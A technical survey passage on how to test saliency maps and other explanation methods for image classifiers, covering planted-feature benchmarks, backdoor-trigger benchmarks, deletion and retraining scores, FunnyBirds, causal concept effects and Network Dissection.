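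Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much the class score would change with a tiny change to each pixel, did best on input dependence. A random region would score about 50% on this test. On input independence, almost every method except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the adjusted dog much more saliency in over 80% of images. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input are especially prone to this because a conspicuous dog changes the input a lot.

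Grad-CAM was the only method near the top on all three metrics. The plain gradient had a low model contrast score, and TCAV could be tested only on model contrast because it does not explain single images. All three metrics measure false positives, meaning unimportant content that an explanation marks as important. They are not designed to detect important content that an explanation leaves out.

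### Making sure the network uses the planted feature

A network can reach high accuracy without learning the intended rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images in which the relevant objects were in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so an attribution map that left out the centre would have been correct.

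Accuracy on held-out images from the same source doesn't show whether a network relies on a shortcut. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images, so accuracy is high either way. The evaluator needs either images in which the planted feature and the label no longer go together, or a dataset in which no other feature helps predict the label.

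Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, chose the second approach. They start with two classes and keep each image's label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. They then alter the image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A classifier that ignores the watermark can expect an accuracy of at most

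p* = max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the label, so p* is 50%. A classifier that does much better must be using the watermark, because guessing would reach 95% accuracy on 200 test images less than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

Zhou and colleagues count saliency anywhere that an alteration could have appeared, and criticise BAM for counting only the region of the object. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top, so a saliency map that highlights this space is correct. They also argue that BAM's images with a grey background differ so much from the training images that a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. Their criticism applies mostly to the experiment with dogs in selected scene classes, where the background alone was enough to identify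 the scene. In the main BAM dataset, objects and scenes are unrelated by design.

For their own test, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of bird species that a network trained on CUB-200-2011 tended to confuse. They used five alterations: a blurred surround, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise and a watermark. Of 100 networks trained with r = 0.5, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these nearly all the saliency should have fallen in the altered region. None of the five saliency methods achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which divides credit among pixels by a rule from game theory. On average, it put 69% of its saliency in regions covering 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

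They also varied r. As r rises towards 1, the birds become informative again and the network may use them. Under the game-theory rule, if the classifier is near-perfect, the altered region should still get a share of at least 1.5 − r, which is all of it at r = 0.5 and at least half at r = 1. SHAP is meant to approximate this rule, but it showed the expected decline only for watermarks.

The 100% standard may be a little strict, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher score, and parts of the bird could shift the scores without changing the predicted class. That would explain some saliency outside the region, but hardly the large differences between alterations.

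### Shortcuts the user does not know about

The evaluator in these experiments knows which feature to look for, but a developer checking whether a classifier has learned a shortcut usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

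They tested whether the networks had learned these shortcuts. For each network, they took images that lacked the planted signal and that the network did not assign to the affected class, added the signal, and measured how often the network's answer switched to that class. They call this proportion the spurious score. They counted a network as a shortcut model if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

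They then compared saliency maps using an index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The ranges below are for four saliency methods on the hand X-rays, with the hospital tag as the shortcut:

| Maps compared | Similarity | What a high value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | The method finds a known shortcut |
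| Shortcut and normal models on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | Nothing looks wrong unless the user has a tagged image |
| Shortcut and normal models on tagged images | 0.51–0.68 | The method raises false alarms |
| Normal model on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.46–0.61 | The method raises false alarms |

The maps highlighted the tag in the shortcut model, but also in the normal model, which did not rely on it. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps of the normal model resembled the tag-only map more closely (0.76) than those of the shortcut model did (0.71). The normal model may have reacted slightly to the tag, since a spurious score below 0.1 rules out frequent changes of answer but not smaller changes in the model's output scores. Still, a user who saw only these maps couldn't tell the two models apart. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blurred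 background.

The evidence on untagged images is weaker. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their maps differed between the two models. But a developer normally has only one model, and so has no second map for comparison.

TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for those concepts by name, and it raised fewer false alarms. It missed the blur, and the scores for ordinary concepts did not show that a model had learned a shortcut. In a study, 200 participants saw either no explanations or explanations from SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), TCAV or a method that ranks training images by influence. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Those who knew nothing about the possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the shortcut model, giving it a median of 3 with each type of explanation.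 Among those who did know, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

Later results are mixed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and concludes that some types may be effective after all. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition for new tools to help online workers identify planted triggers in large image classifiers. The entries set a new record on an earlier benchmark, but the paper reports that helping people identify triggers reliably remains difficult.

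Pasted tags look artificial. *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* (Balayn, 2023) avoids this with six sets of images whose biases come from choosing photographs instead of editing them. One set contains ambulances and vans, one contains men and women, and four contain lobsters, sharks and trout chosen in different ways. Each set comes with saliency maps for one model and with people's descriptions of the concepts in those maps. The descriptions are meant for the method in *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021), which combines such labels into a description of the model's overall behaviour.

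A bias of this kind is closer to one a developer might encounter, but the evaluator knows less about its effect. Suppose someone selects only trout photographs that include a person's hand. The network may learn to use the hand, the riverbank behind it or the fish. The evaluator cannot use the concept descriptions to find out which, because they come from saliency maps, which are among the explanations under test. The evaluator would have to test the model on photographs of trout without hands and of other fish with hands.

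### Backdoors and matched controls

More recent benchmarks include a check that the network relies on the intended feature. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use backdoors, hidden rules that make a network choose a particular class whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. They add the trigger to some training images, change their labels to that class and retrain the network. In their experiments, the trigger changed the network's answer in up to 100% of cases, which directly shows that the network uses it.

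An attribution method then explains one of these wrong answers. The evaluator replaces the pixels that the method ranks highest with the same pixels from the clean image. If the method has found the trigger, the score for the target class should fall and the score for the correct class should recover. Yang and colleagues require both, because a method could lower the target class's score just by finding pixels that disrupt the network. Because they have a clean copy of every image, they also don't have to fill the gaps with grey. They scored benchmarks on four criteria that they chose themselves, and theirs came first with 3.5 points out of 4.

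*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also bases its ground truth on intervention. It alters a group of features by a fixed rule and derives the group's importance from the effect.

Triggers and tags are still very different from the subtle evidence in a medical image. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained control classifiers to each detect one structure from a dermatologists' checklist, such as pigment networks or blood vessels. They then tested whether explanation methods could identify which structure each classifier had learned. The methods included TCAV and a counterfactual audit, in which an image generator increases one structure while its other settings stay fixed, and the evaluator measures the change in the classifier's output.

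In their first design, which failed, Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a structure called blue-whitish veil, using images that another model had scored high or low for veil. Only 41 of the 33,126 images scored 0.5 or more, so the two groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in blood vessels. The audit failed the rule they had fixed in advance, because it reported that the classifier responded mainly to vessels and pigmentation. TCAV passed, but its examples of veil came from the same scores and had the same imbalance, so the test favoured it.

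The second design paired images that differed greatly in one structure and were similar in the other six. The audit identified the right structure for all 16 of these matched controls, and TCAV did so for 11. A simple regression of the classifier's output on concept scores also identified all 16, but this was an easy test for regression, which goes wrong when concepts occur together, because the matching had removed most of that difficulty. The audit also has a weakness, since increasing one structure in the generator often changed others.

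Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which gave the networks nothing real to learn. Under the rule for recognising a successful control, four of them would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector. Testing only the real controls would not have shown how easily a classifier could pass. Rahman and colleagues note that even for a matched control, the experimenter has "a known training target, not a known mechanism", because the classifier may use something that occurs alongside the structure instead of the structure itself.

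### What a failure or a pass is worth

Yang and Kim argue that an explanation method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones. Failure is therefore a good reason for suspicion, provided that the evaluator has checked which features the network relies on and used the method properly. Zhang and colleagues show how much the settings matter. After their trained network ignored half the evidence, they set a network's weights by hand to count pixels of certain colours, so that they knew the correct map for certain. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank starting image and the real one, failed their test when the starting image was black. It passed when the starting image matched the true background, a very dark grey, so an evaluator who tried only black would have rejected the method because of a poor setting.

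*ShapBPT* (2026) goes further and replaces the network with a formula that calculates the fraction of the labelled object that is visible. The important features are then known with certainty, but methods such as Grad-CAM cannot be tested because the formula has no internal layers. Making the ground truth more certain also makes the model less like the classifiers that people want explained, so a method that fails on a hand-made model may not fail on a trained one.

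Passing one of these tests is even weaker evidence than failing one. Grad-CAM did well on all three BAM metrics, yet in the experiment by Rao and colleagues it highlighted a photograph that had no connection to the score. BAM didn't expose this problem because it averages saliency over one large object, and a coarse map can get that average right. Zhang and colleagues point out that one failure disproves the claim that a method works for every model of a given type, but one pass cannot prove it.

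Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train models that are certain to use known features and check that their chosen explanation method highlights those features. This test is most useful when the planted feature resembles the one that the real classifier might be using. If developers suspect that a classifier relies on a faint scanner mark in the corner of an X-ray, the planted feature should also be faint, small and in the corner.

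## Removing labelled content and measuring the change

Testing with planted features requires training a new classifier, but a deletion test can check an explanation of an existing one. The evaluator removes the content that the explanation marks as important and measures how much the classifier's output changes. The basic version removes pixels and needs no labels, but labels let the evaluator remove a whole object.

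Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, tried an early version of this test on a scene-classifying network. They used photographs from SUN, a dataset with outlines of the objects in each scene. Starting from a photograph that the network classified correctly, they repeatedly removed whichever object lowered the correct class's score least, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. This left roughly the minimum needed for a correct classification. Beds remained in 87% of bedrooms, walls in 28% and windows in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores and paintings in 81% of art galleries.

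But a bed often fills much of a bedroom photograph, and removing a large object damages the picture more than removing a small one. The 87% could therefore reflect the bed's size as well as its meaning.

### Four scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned removal into two scores for saliency maps. For the deletion score, the evaluator:

1. ranks the pixels from most to least salient;
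2. sets the next batch of pixels to a constant value and records the classifier's probability for the class;
3. repeats this until no pixels are left, then computes the area under the curve of probability against the fraction removed.

If f is the probability and x_k is the image after k of n equal batches, the area is

(1/n) Σ_{k=1..n} [f(x_{k−1}) + f(x_k)] / 2

A low deletion score is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the most salient pixels first, so a high score is good.

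On ImageNet photographs, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion with one standard network, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE had an advantage because its random masking is close to what the scores measure. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) had the same kind of advantage. It combines heatmaps for named concepts and weights each concept by how far the class probability falls when that concept's region is set to zero. It had the best deletion and insertion scores of nine methods.

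Papers use "deletion" for different procedures. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher score is better. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports results for both orders.

Two other scores apply to explanations that select a fixed set of important content, r. They come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

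sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that removing the selected content changed the prediction a lot. Low sufficiency, confusingly, means that the selected content was nearly sufficient by itself. Both scores depend on how much content r includes. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that this amount is hard to choose, and that scores are not comparable across datasets that use different amounts. One solution is to average over several amounts.

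### Removing a whole object

If a dataset outlines the bed in an image, researchers can remove the whole bed. Removing the most salient 10% of pixels instead might only make holes in it, and the classifier could still recognise it. The outline also lets researchers test an explanation such as "because of the bed", which does not rank pixels.

The evaluator needs a control to separate the effect of the missing bed from the effect of damaging the picture. For each control, the evaluator removes regions of the same shape and size from 20 other places in the photograph and averages the results. The numbers below are invented.

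| Removed | Share of picture | "Bedroom" score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.90 | – |
| Bed | 25% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Bed-sized control | 25% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Curtains | 10% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Curtain-sized control | 10% | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The bed has a comprehensiveness of 0.50 and the curtains 0.35, but subtracting the controls leaves 0.25 for the bed and 0.30 for the curtains, which reverses their order of importance. Sufficiency needs a control too. If the bed alone scores 0.70, its sufficiency is 0.20, but this means little unless other regions of the same size score below 0.70 on their own.

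The control should match the object's shape as well as its area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph, either as random pixels or as one random rectangle, and trained a new network on each set of damaged images. Accuracy was 71% with the pixels removed and 28% with the rectangle removed. A control made of scattered pixels would therefore make almost any object look important.

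Controls can also remove something relevant. In the example, some of the bed-sized regions would cover the curtains, making the bed look less important than it is. Labels help because they show which objects each control covers.

### What to put in the gap

Every way of removing an object leaves something in its place:

| Replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Grey or another constant colour | Creates sharp edges and unnatural shapes |
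| Blur | May leave enough detail to recognise the object |
| Pixels from a matching image | Requires a matching image |
| Inpainting (a generated background) | May restore the object or add new evidence |
| Masking inside the network | Depends on the network's architecture |

Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may predict "balloon" when shown an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas. For insertion, they therefore start from a blurred image, which avoids sharp edges around the inserted pixels. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch.

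Inpainting fills the removed region without leaving an obvious hole. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that replace tumours or other lesions with realistic healthy tissue. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses inpainting to look for backdoor triggers. For high-resolution images, a diffusion model (a type of image generator) repaints one segment at a time, and the researchers check whether the classifier's answer changes. When a bed is removed from a bedroom image, the most plausible way to fill the gap may be with another bed, so the evaluator should inspect the result before running the classifier.

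The generator can also add evidence to the image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies classifiers that detect AI-generated pictures, and a region repainted by a diffusion model contains the same traces that these classifiers rely on. The study instead replaces regions with pixels from a paired source image.

Masking inside the network avoids the need to choose a replacement for the whole object. Elisha and colleagues pass the object's mask through a convolutional network along with the image, and at each layer keep only the activations that come from visible pixels. At the first layer, they fill a narrow border with the average of neighbouring visible pixels. They use this technique to compute concept vectors from irregular regions, but it could also work in a deletion test. The technique can't be applied directly to vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and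 exchange information between them. Elisha and colleagues take their patches from a middle layer, where the visible patches may already contain information about the deleted object.

### Unfamiliar images and retraining

The main objection to deletion tests is that the altered images may lie outside the training distribution, unlike any the classifier learned from. The classifier's output may then change because the image is unusual, even if the removed content did not matter to the original prediction.

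Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task.

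In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", the evaluator computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on each altered dataset. If the maps are good, removing these pixels should lower the new networks' accuracy more than removing random pixels does. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random removal at every level. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants of SmoothGrad, did much better than random removal.

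Although retraining solves one problem, it means testing a different network from the one that the explanation describes. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. In the earlier example, the classifier recognises wolves by snow. A faithful map highlights the snow, so ROAR removes it, but the retrained network can learn to recognise the wolf itself, and accuracy may barely fall. A map that highlighted both wolf and snow would score well, even though the original classifier ignored the wolf.

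Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. The wolf example shows how this could be wrong. ROAR is better suited to comparing methods across a dataset than to checking an explanation of a particular classifier.

### Clues in the shape of the gap

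Retraining also lets a network learn from the gaps left by the removed pixels. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right, removing the pixels that a good map highlights will remove the object, but the retrained network can still answer from the position of the gap. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on masks showing which pixels were missing. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

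Object masks have the same weakness, since a grey, bed-shaped gap still shows that there was a bed. Removing a rectangle around the object hides the outline but also removes some of the surroundings, so the control should be a rectangle too.

Rong and colleagues made the gaps harder to detect. They replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting direct neighbours by 1/6 and diagonal neighbours by 1/12, and added a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels were also missing, they solved the equations for all the missing pixels together.

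They then ranked eight explanation methods in different ways and measured how well the rankings agreed, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant colour and retrained the classifier, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings (−0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other.

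"A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods" concludes that retraining is unnecessary and introduces a faster test called ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took about 1% of ROAR's computing time. Because it doesn't retrain, it tests the classifier that the evaluator wants to explain. This answers the objection that ROAR measures a different model. But agreement between the two tests doesn't prove that either is right, because they could share a bias.

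Song and colleagues found evidence that ROAR and ROAD share a bias towards blurred saliency maps. They blurred maps without using the classifier or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the model. The blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its maps improved their ROAR results.

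The scores could still be right, because blurring can make a noisy map more accurate by averaging out errors. Comparing random pixels with random rectangles gives stronger evidence of bias, since neither contains any information about a classifier. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness along with its score. If explanations rank labelled objects instead of pixels, the test removes the same shapes for every method, and this particular bias disappears.

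### FunnyBirds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, dealt with unfamiliar images by including birds with missing parts in the training. They created 50 species of cartoon-like bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. A program draws the scenes, so it can redraw the same bird without its beak and leave no hole in the image.

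Some of the training birds also lack parts. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label gives those species equal probability. The network therefore learns how to classify a bird that has no beak. If removing the beak changes its output, the change is unlikely to occur just because the image differs from the training images.

To compare different kinds of explanation, Hesse and colleagues convert each one into an importance score for every part. For a saliency map, this can be the total saliency on the part. A part counts as important if its score passes a threshold. They then run these tests:

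- **Sufficient parts.** Do the important parts include a combination that is enough to identify the species?
- **Preservation.** Does the prediction stay the same when only the important parts remain?
- **Deletion.** Does the prediction change when the important parts are removed?
- **Distractibility.** Does the explanation leave out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the class's raw score by less than 5%?
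- **Single deletion.** Does the order of the importance scores match the order of the changes when each part is removed alone?
- **Target sensitivity.** If a bird shares its beak and wings with one species and its feet and tail with another, do the explanations for those two species favour the right parts?

The first four form a completeness score, which also penalises explanations that include too much. Single deletion gives the correctness score:

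correctness = 1/2 + ρ/2

Here ρ is the average rank correlation between stated and measured importance, so a score of 0.5 means no relationship.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, had the highest overall score. Among methods that work with every network tested, Integrated Gradients did best on average. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to be less complete, possibly because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. The ranking of methods also changed between networks, so a good result on one network may not hold for another.

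Every method was weak on correctness, and later scores are still low. Elisha and colleagues report 0.56 for Grad-CAM and 0.64 for ConEx, which correspond to average rank correlations of only 0.12 and 0.28. ConEx also received the five bird parts as its concepts, so it did not have to discover them.

The main limitation of FunnyBirds is that its images are unrealistic. The birds have five separate parts, whereas evidence in photographs is less neatly divided. Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but these made little difference because the networks learned to ignore them. They recommend testing on natural images as well. Another limitation is that FunnyBirds tests explanation methods on specially trained networks. An evaluator could train a scene classifier on rooms with missing beds in the same way, but this would produce a different classifier from the one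 that needed explaining.

### The causal effect of a concept

The tests so far mostly explain one prediction at a time. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept across many images. If C is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the effect on the output f for image I is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

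E is the average over images, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the concept while keeping everything else the same. Without "do", the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, and these usually differ in other ways. For example, if cars and bicycles often appear together, images with cars will get higher "bicycle" scores even from a classifier that ignores cars.

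Goyal and colleagues tested this with pictures of horizontal and vertical bars. In one dataset, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. Despite this correlation, changing a bar's colour had no effect on the classifier's prediction. TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

They also pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, a pair of scenes that they chose because classifiers easily confuse them. With scenes that were easier to tell apart, the classifiers tended to ignore the object. Since they had each photograph with and without the object, they could measure the true effect on the "bathroom" score:

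| Bathrooms / showers with the object | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Difference from labels alone | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The labels overstated the effect every time. TCAV's numbers are even higher, but they are not directly comparable because TCAV measures how often the concept would raise a score, not by how much. The result for the bars is clearer evidence against TCAV, since the true effect there was zero.

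Ordinary photographs rarely come in such pairs, so Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator to produce two pictures that differ only in the concept. The resulting estimates, shown in the third column, were close to the true effects. Editing an existing photograph was less accurate. Comparing original photographs with edited versions gave an estimate of 0.35 when the true effect was 0.69. An evaluator who wants to explain a classifier's output for a particular photograph needs an estimate based on editing.

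The generator can also confuse concepts that occur together, for instance by drawing a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The class itself should have a large effect on its own score, and a meaningless concept assigned at random should have almost no effect (0.003 in their test with coloured digits). Failing either check suggests that the estimates are wrong, though they could still be wrong after passing both.

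An average can hide effects that cancel out. If adding a desk raises the "bedroom" score by 0.2 in half the photographs and lowers it by 0.2 in the rest, the average effect is zero. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for text classifiers, therefore also defines the effect for a single example, as the change in the classifier's output when only the concept changes.

### Redundant evidence

Even a perfectly realistic removal can mislead when either of two cues is enough, as in the earlier example of beds and pillows. These invented scores are for a bedroom with a bed and a pile of pillows on a chair:

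| What is in the photograph | "Bedroom" score |
|---|---|
| Bed and pillows | 0.90 |
| Bed only | 0.88 |
| Pillows only | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing the bed lowers the classifier's score by 0.03, removing the pillows lowers it by 0.02, and removing both lowers it by 0.80. An explanation that named only the bed would have a comprehensiveness of 0.03, even though the classifier uses the bed.

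An evaluator can divide the credit between the bed and the pillows by averaging each one's effect over the order of removal. Removing the bed lowers the score by 0.03 if it goes first and by 0.78 if the pillows have already gone, an average of 0.405. The average for the pillows is 0.395, and the two add up to the full drop of 0.80. This takes much more computation with more objects. A scene with 20 labelled objects has 190 pairs but over a million possible combinations, so an evaluator has to test likely substitutes or take a random sample.

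The procedure that Zhou and colleagues used on scenes handles redundancy only partly. If either the bed or the pillows were enough for the classification, it would remove the pillows first, because that lowers the classifier's score less, and then keep the bed. The final image would correctly show that the bed is enough, but not that the pillows would have been enough too.

Hooker and colleagues point out that even after retraining, accuracy under ROAR may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone, and they look for a sudden drop as they remove more pixels. With labelled objects, the evaluator can search for these copies more directly. If removing the bed changes nothing, the next step is to remove the bed together with the pillows, the bedside table or anything else that usually appears with it, before concluding that the classifier ignores beds.

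## Naming a network's internal units with labelled scenes and actions

Deleting the bed from a photograph can show that the classifier's output depends on the bed, but not which units in the network respond to beds. Network Dissection looks for those units and names them after the concepts labelled in the Broden dataset. An evaluator has to check whether each name describes when its unit is active, and whether the classifier uses that unit to reach its output.

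Under the definition in Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing that part alters the role the concept plays in the prediction. Network Dissection measures only how well a part's activity coincides with the concept.

### How Network Dissection names a unit

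The method of Bau and colleagues needs no training and no gradients. For each unit k, the evaluator:

1. runs every Broden image through the network and stores the unit's activation maps;
2. finds the threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the whole dataset;
3. enlarges each map to the size of the labelled masks and keeps the pixels that reach T_k, which gives a mask M_k for each image;
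4. compares M_k with the mask L_c of every concept c, using

   IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

5. names the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The sums run over the whole dataset, so each unit gets one score per concept rather than one per image. They exclude images that have no labels in c's category, because an image that nobody labelled for texture may still contain stripes. A unit can score above 0.04 for several concepts, but it is named only after the highest-scoring one. To compare networks, Bau and colleagues count the different names given to a layer's units.

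The following numbers are invented and are in thousands of pixels. The dataset has 1,000,000, so the unit highlights 5,000.

| Concept | Labelled area | Overlap with the unit | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 4,000 | 1,800 | 7,200 | 0.25 |
| Bed | 30,000 | 2,000 | 33,000 | 0.06 |

The unit is named a lamp detector, although beds make up 40% of the area it highlights and lamps only 36%. "Bed" scores lower because most bed pixels don't activate the unit. Someone who sees only the name will not learn that the unit also responds to parts of beds.

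Some methods allow names that join several concepts with logical operators. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) does this and still uses IoU. Joining concepts would not help in this case. "Lamp or bed" covers 76% of the highlighted area, but its IoU is 3,800/35,200, or 0.11, so "lamp" alone would still score higher.

The 0.5% threshold also limits the score. If a concept covers 15% of the pixels, a unit that highlights 0.5% of them can have an IoU of at most 0.5/15, or 0.033. A unit that responded only to walls could therefore go unnamed if walls covered that much of the dataset.

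### Is an IoU of 0.04 enough?

Freiesleben finds the IoU scores unimpressive. Bau and colleagues don't explain why an IoU of 0.04 should be enough to name a unit, and even the best units they show have an IoU of about 0.30. One of their networks also had up to 37 units named "airplane", which fits badly with the idea that a network stores each concept in one place.

The ceiling accounts for some of the low scores, but chance alone would produce much lower ones. If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels and a unit highlights a random 0.5%, the expected IoU is about 0.0025. Picking the best of 1,197 concepts raises the IoU expected by chance, so a fairer comparison would run the whole procedure on units that should have no particular meaning.

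Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of different names fell by 80%. The names therefore reflect something about the original units that random mixtures of the same activations mostly lack.

The same experiment shows that accuracy depends little on whether individual units can be named. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that when the later layers were retrained, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9% without rotation. A network may therefore distinguish beds even if an evaluator finds no bed unit, since the information may be spread over several units.

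A low IoU can also come from a unit that detects an object well but outlines it badly. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a unit in a scene classifier whose IoU with airplanes was only 0.09. On images not used to train the network, the unit's peak activation alone separated the two airplane classes in ImageNet from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

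To check the names more directly, Bau and colleagues showed online workers the 15 image patches that activated a unit most and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They tested only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71% of the names from Network Dissection and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Acceptance of Network Dissection's names in the last layer also varied by type of concept, with 86% accepted for scene units, 75% for object units and 39% for texture units.

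### Adding actions to the vocabulary

Broden has no actions, so Network Dissection could describe a video classifier only by the objects, scenes and textures that its units respond to. Monfort and colleagues added actions in *Multi-Moments in Time*. They took the middle frame from 500 random clips per class in Moments in Time, Kinetics and Something-Something, and then put the frames through several rounds of checks by online workers:

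1. At least twice, workers answered whether the clip's action was visible in the frame.
2. Other workers drew boxes around the regions that mattered most for recognising the action, or skipped the frame if there were none.
3. Monfort and colleagues kept only the areas where boxes from different rounds overlapped.
4. Workers looked at the cropped regions and confirmed that they could still recognise the action.

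This left 67,468 frames from 549 action classes, a dataset they call Action Regions. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to recognise actions. They then ran Network Dissection on the 2,048 units in its last block, treating each box as a mask, as if it were an object's outline.

| Vocabulary | Units with a name | Different names |
|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,351 | 185 |
| Action Regions | 1,995 | 140 |
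| Both | 2,023 | 211 |

With the combined vocabulary, 120 of the 211 names were actions. The others were 33 scenes, 26 objects, 26 textures, 5 parts and 1 material.

The network was the same in all three rows, so the 672 additional named units result from the larger vocabulary. Monfort and colleagues conclude that leaving out actions misses much of what such a network has learned, but the increase shows only that many of its units match regions people associate with an action better than they match anything in Broden, and that a unit may be unnamed simply because the evaluator had no word for it.

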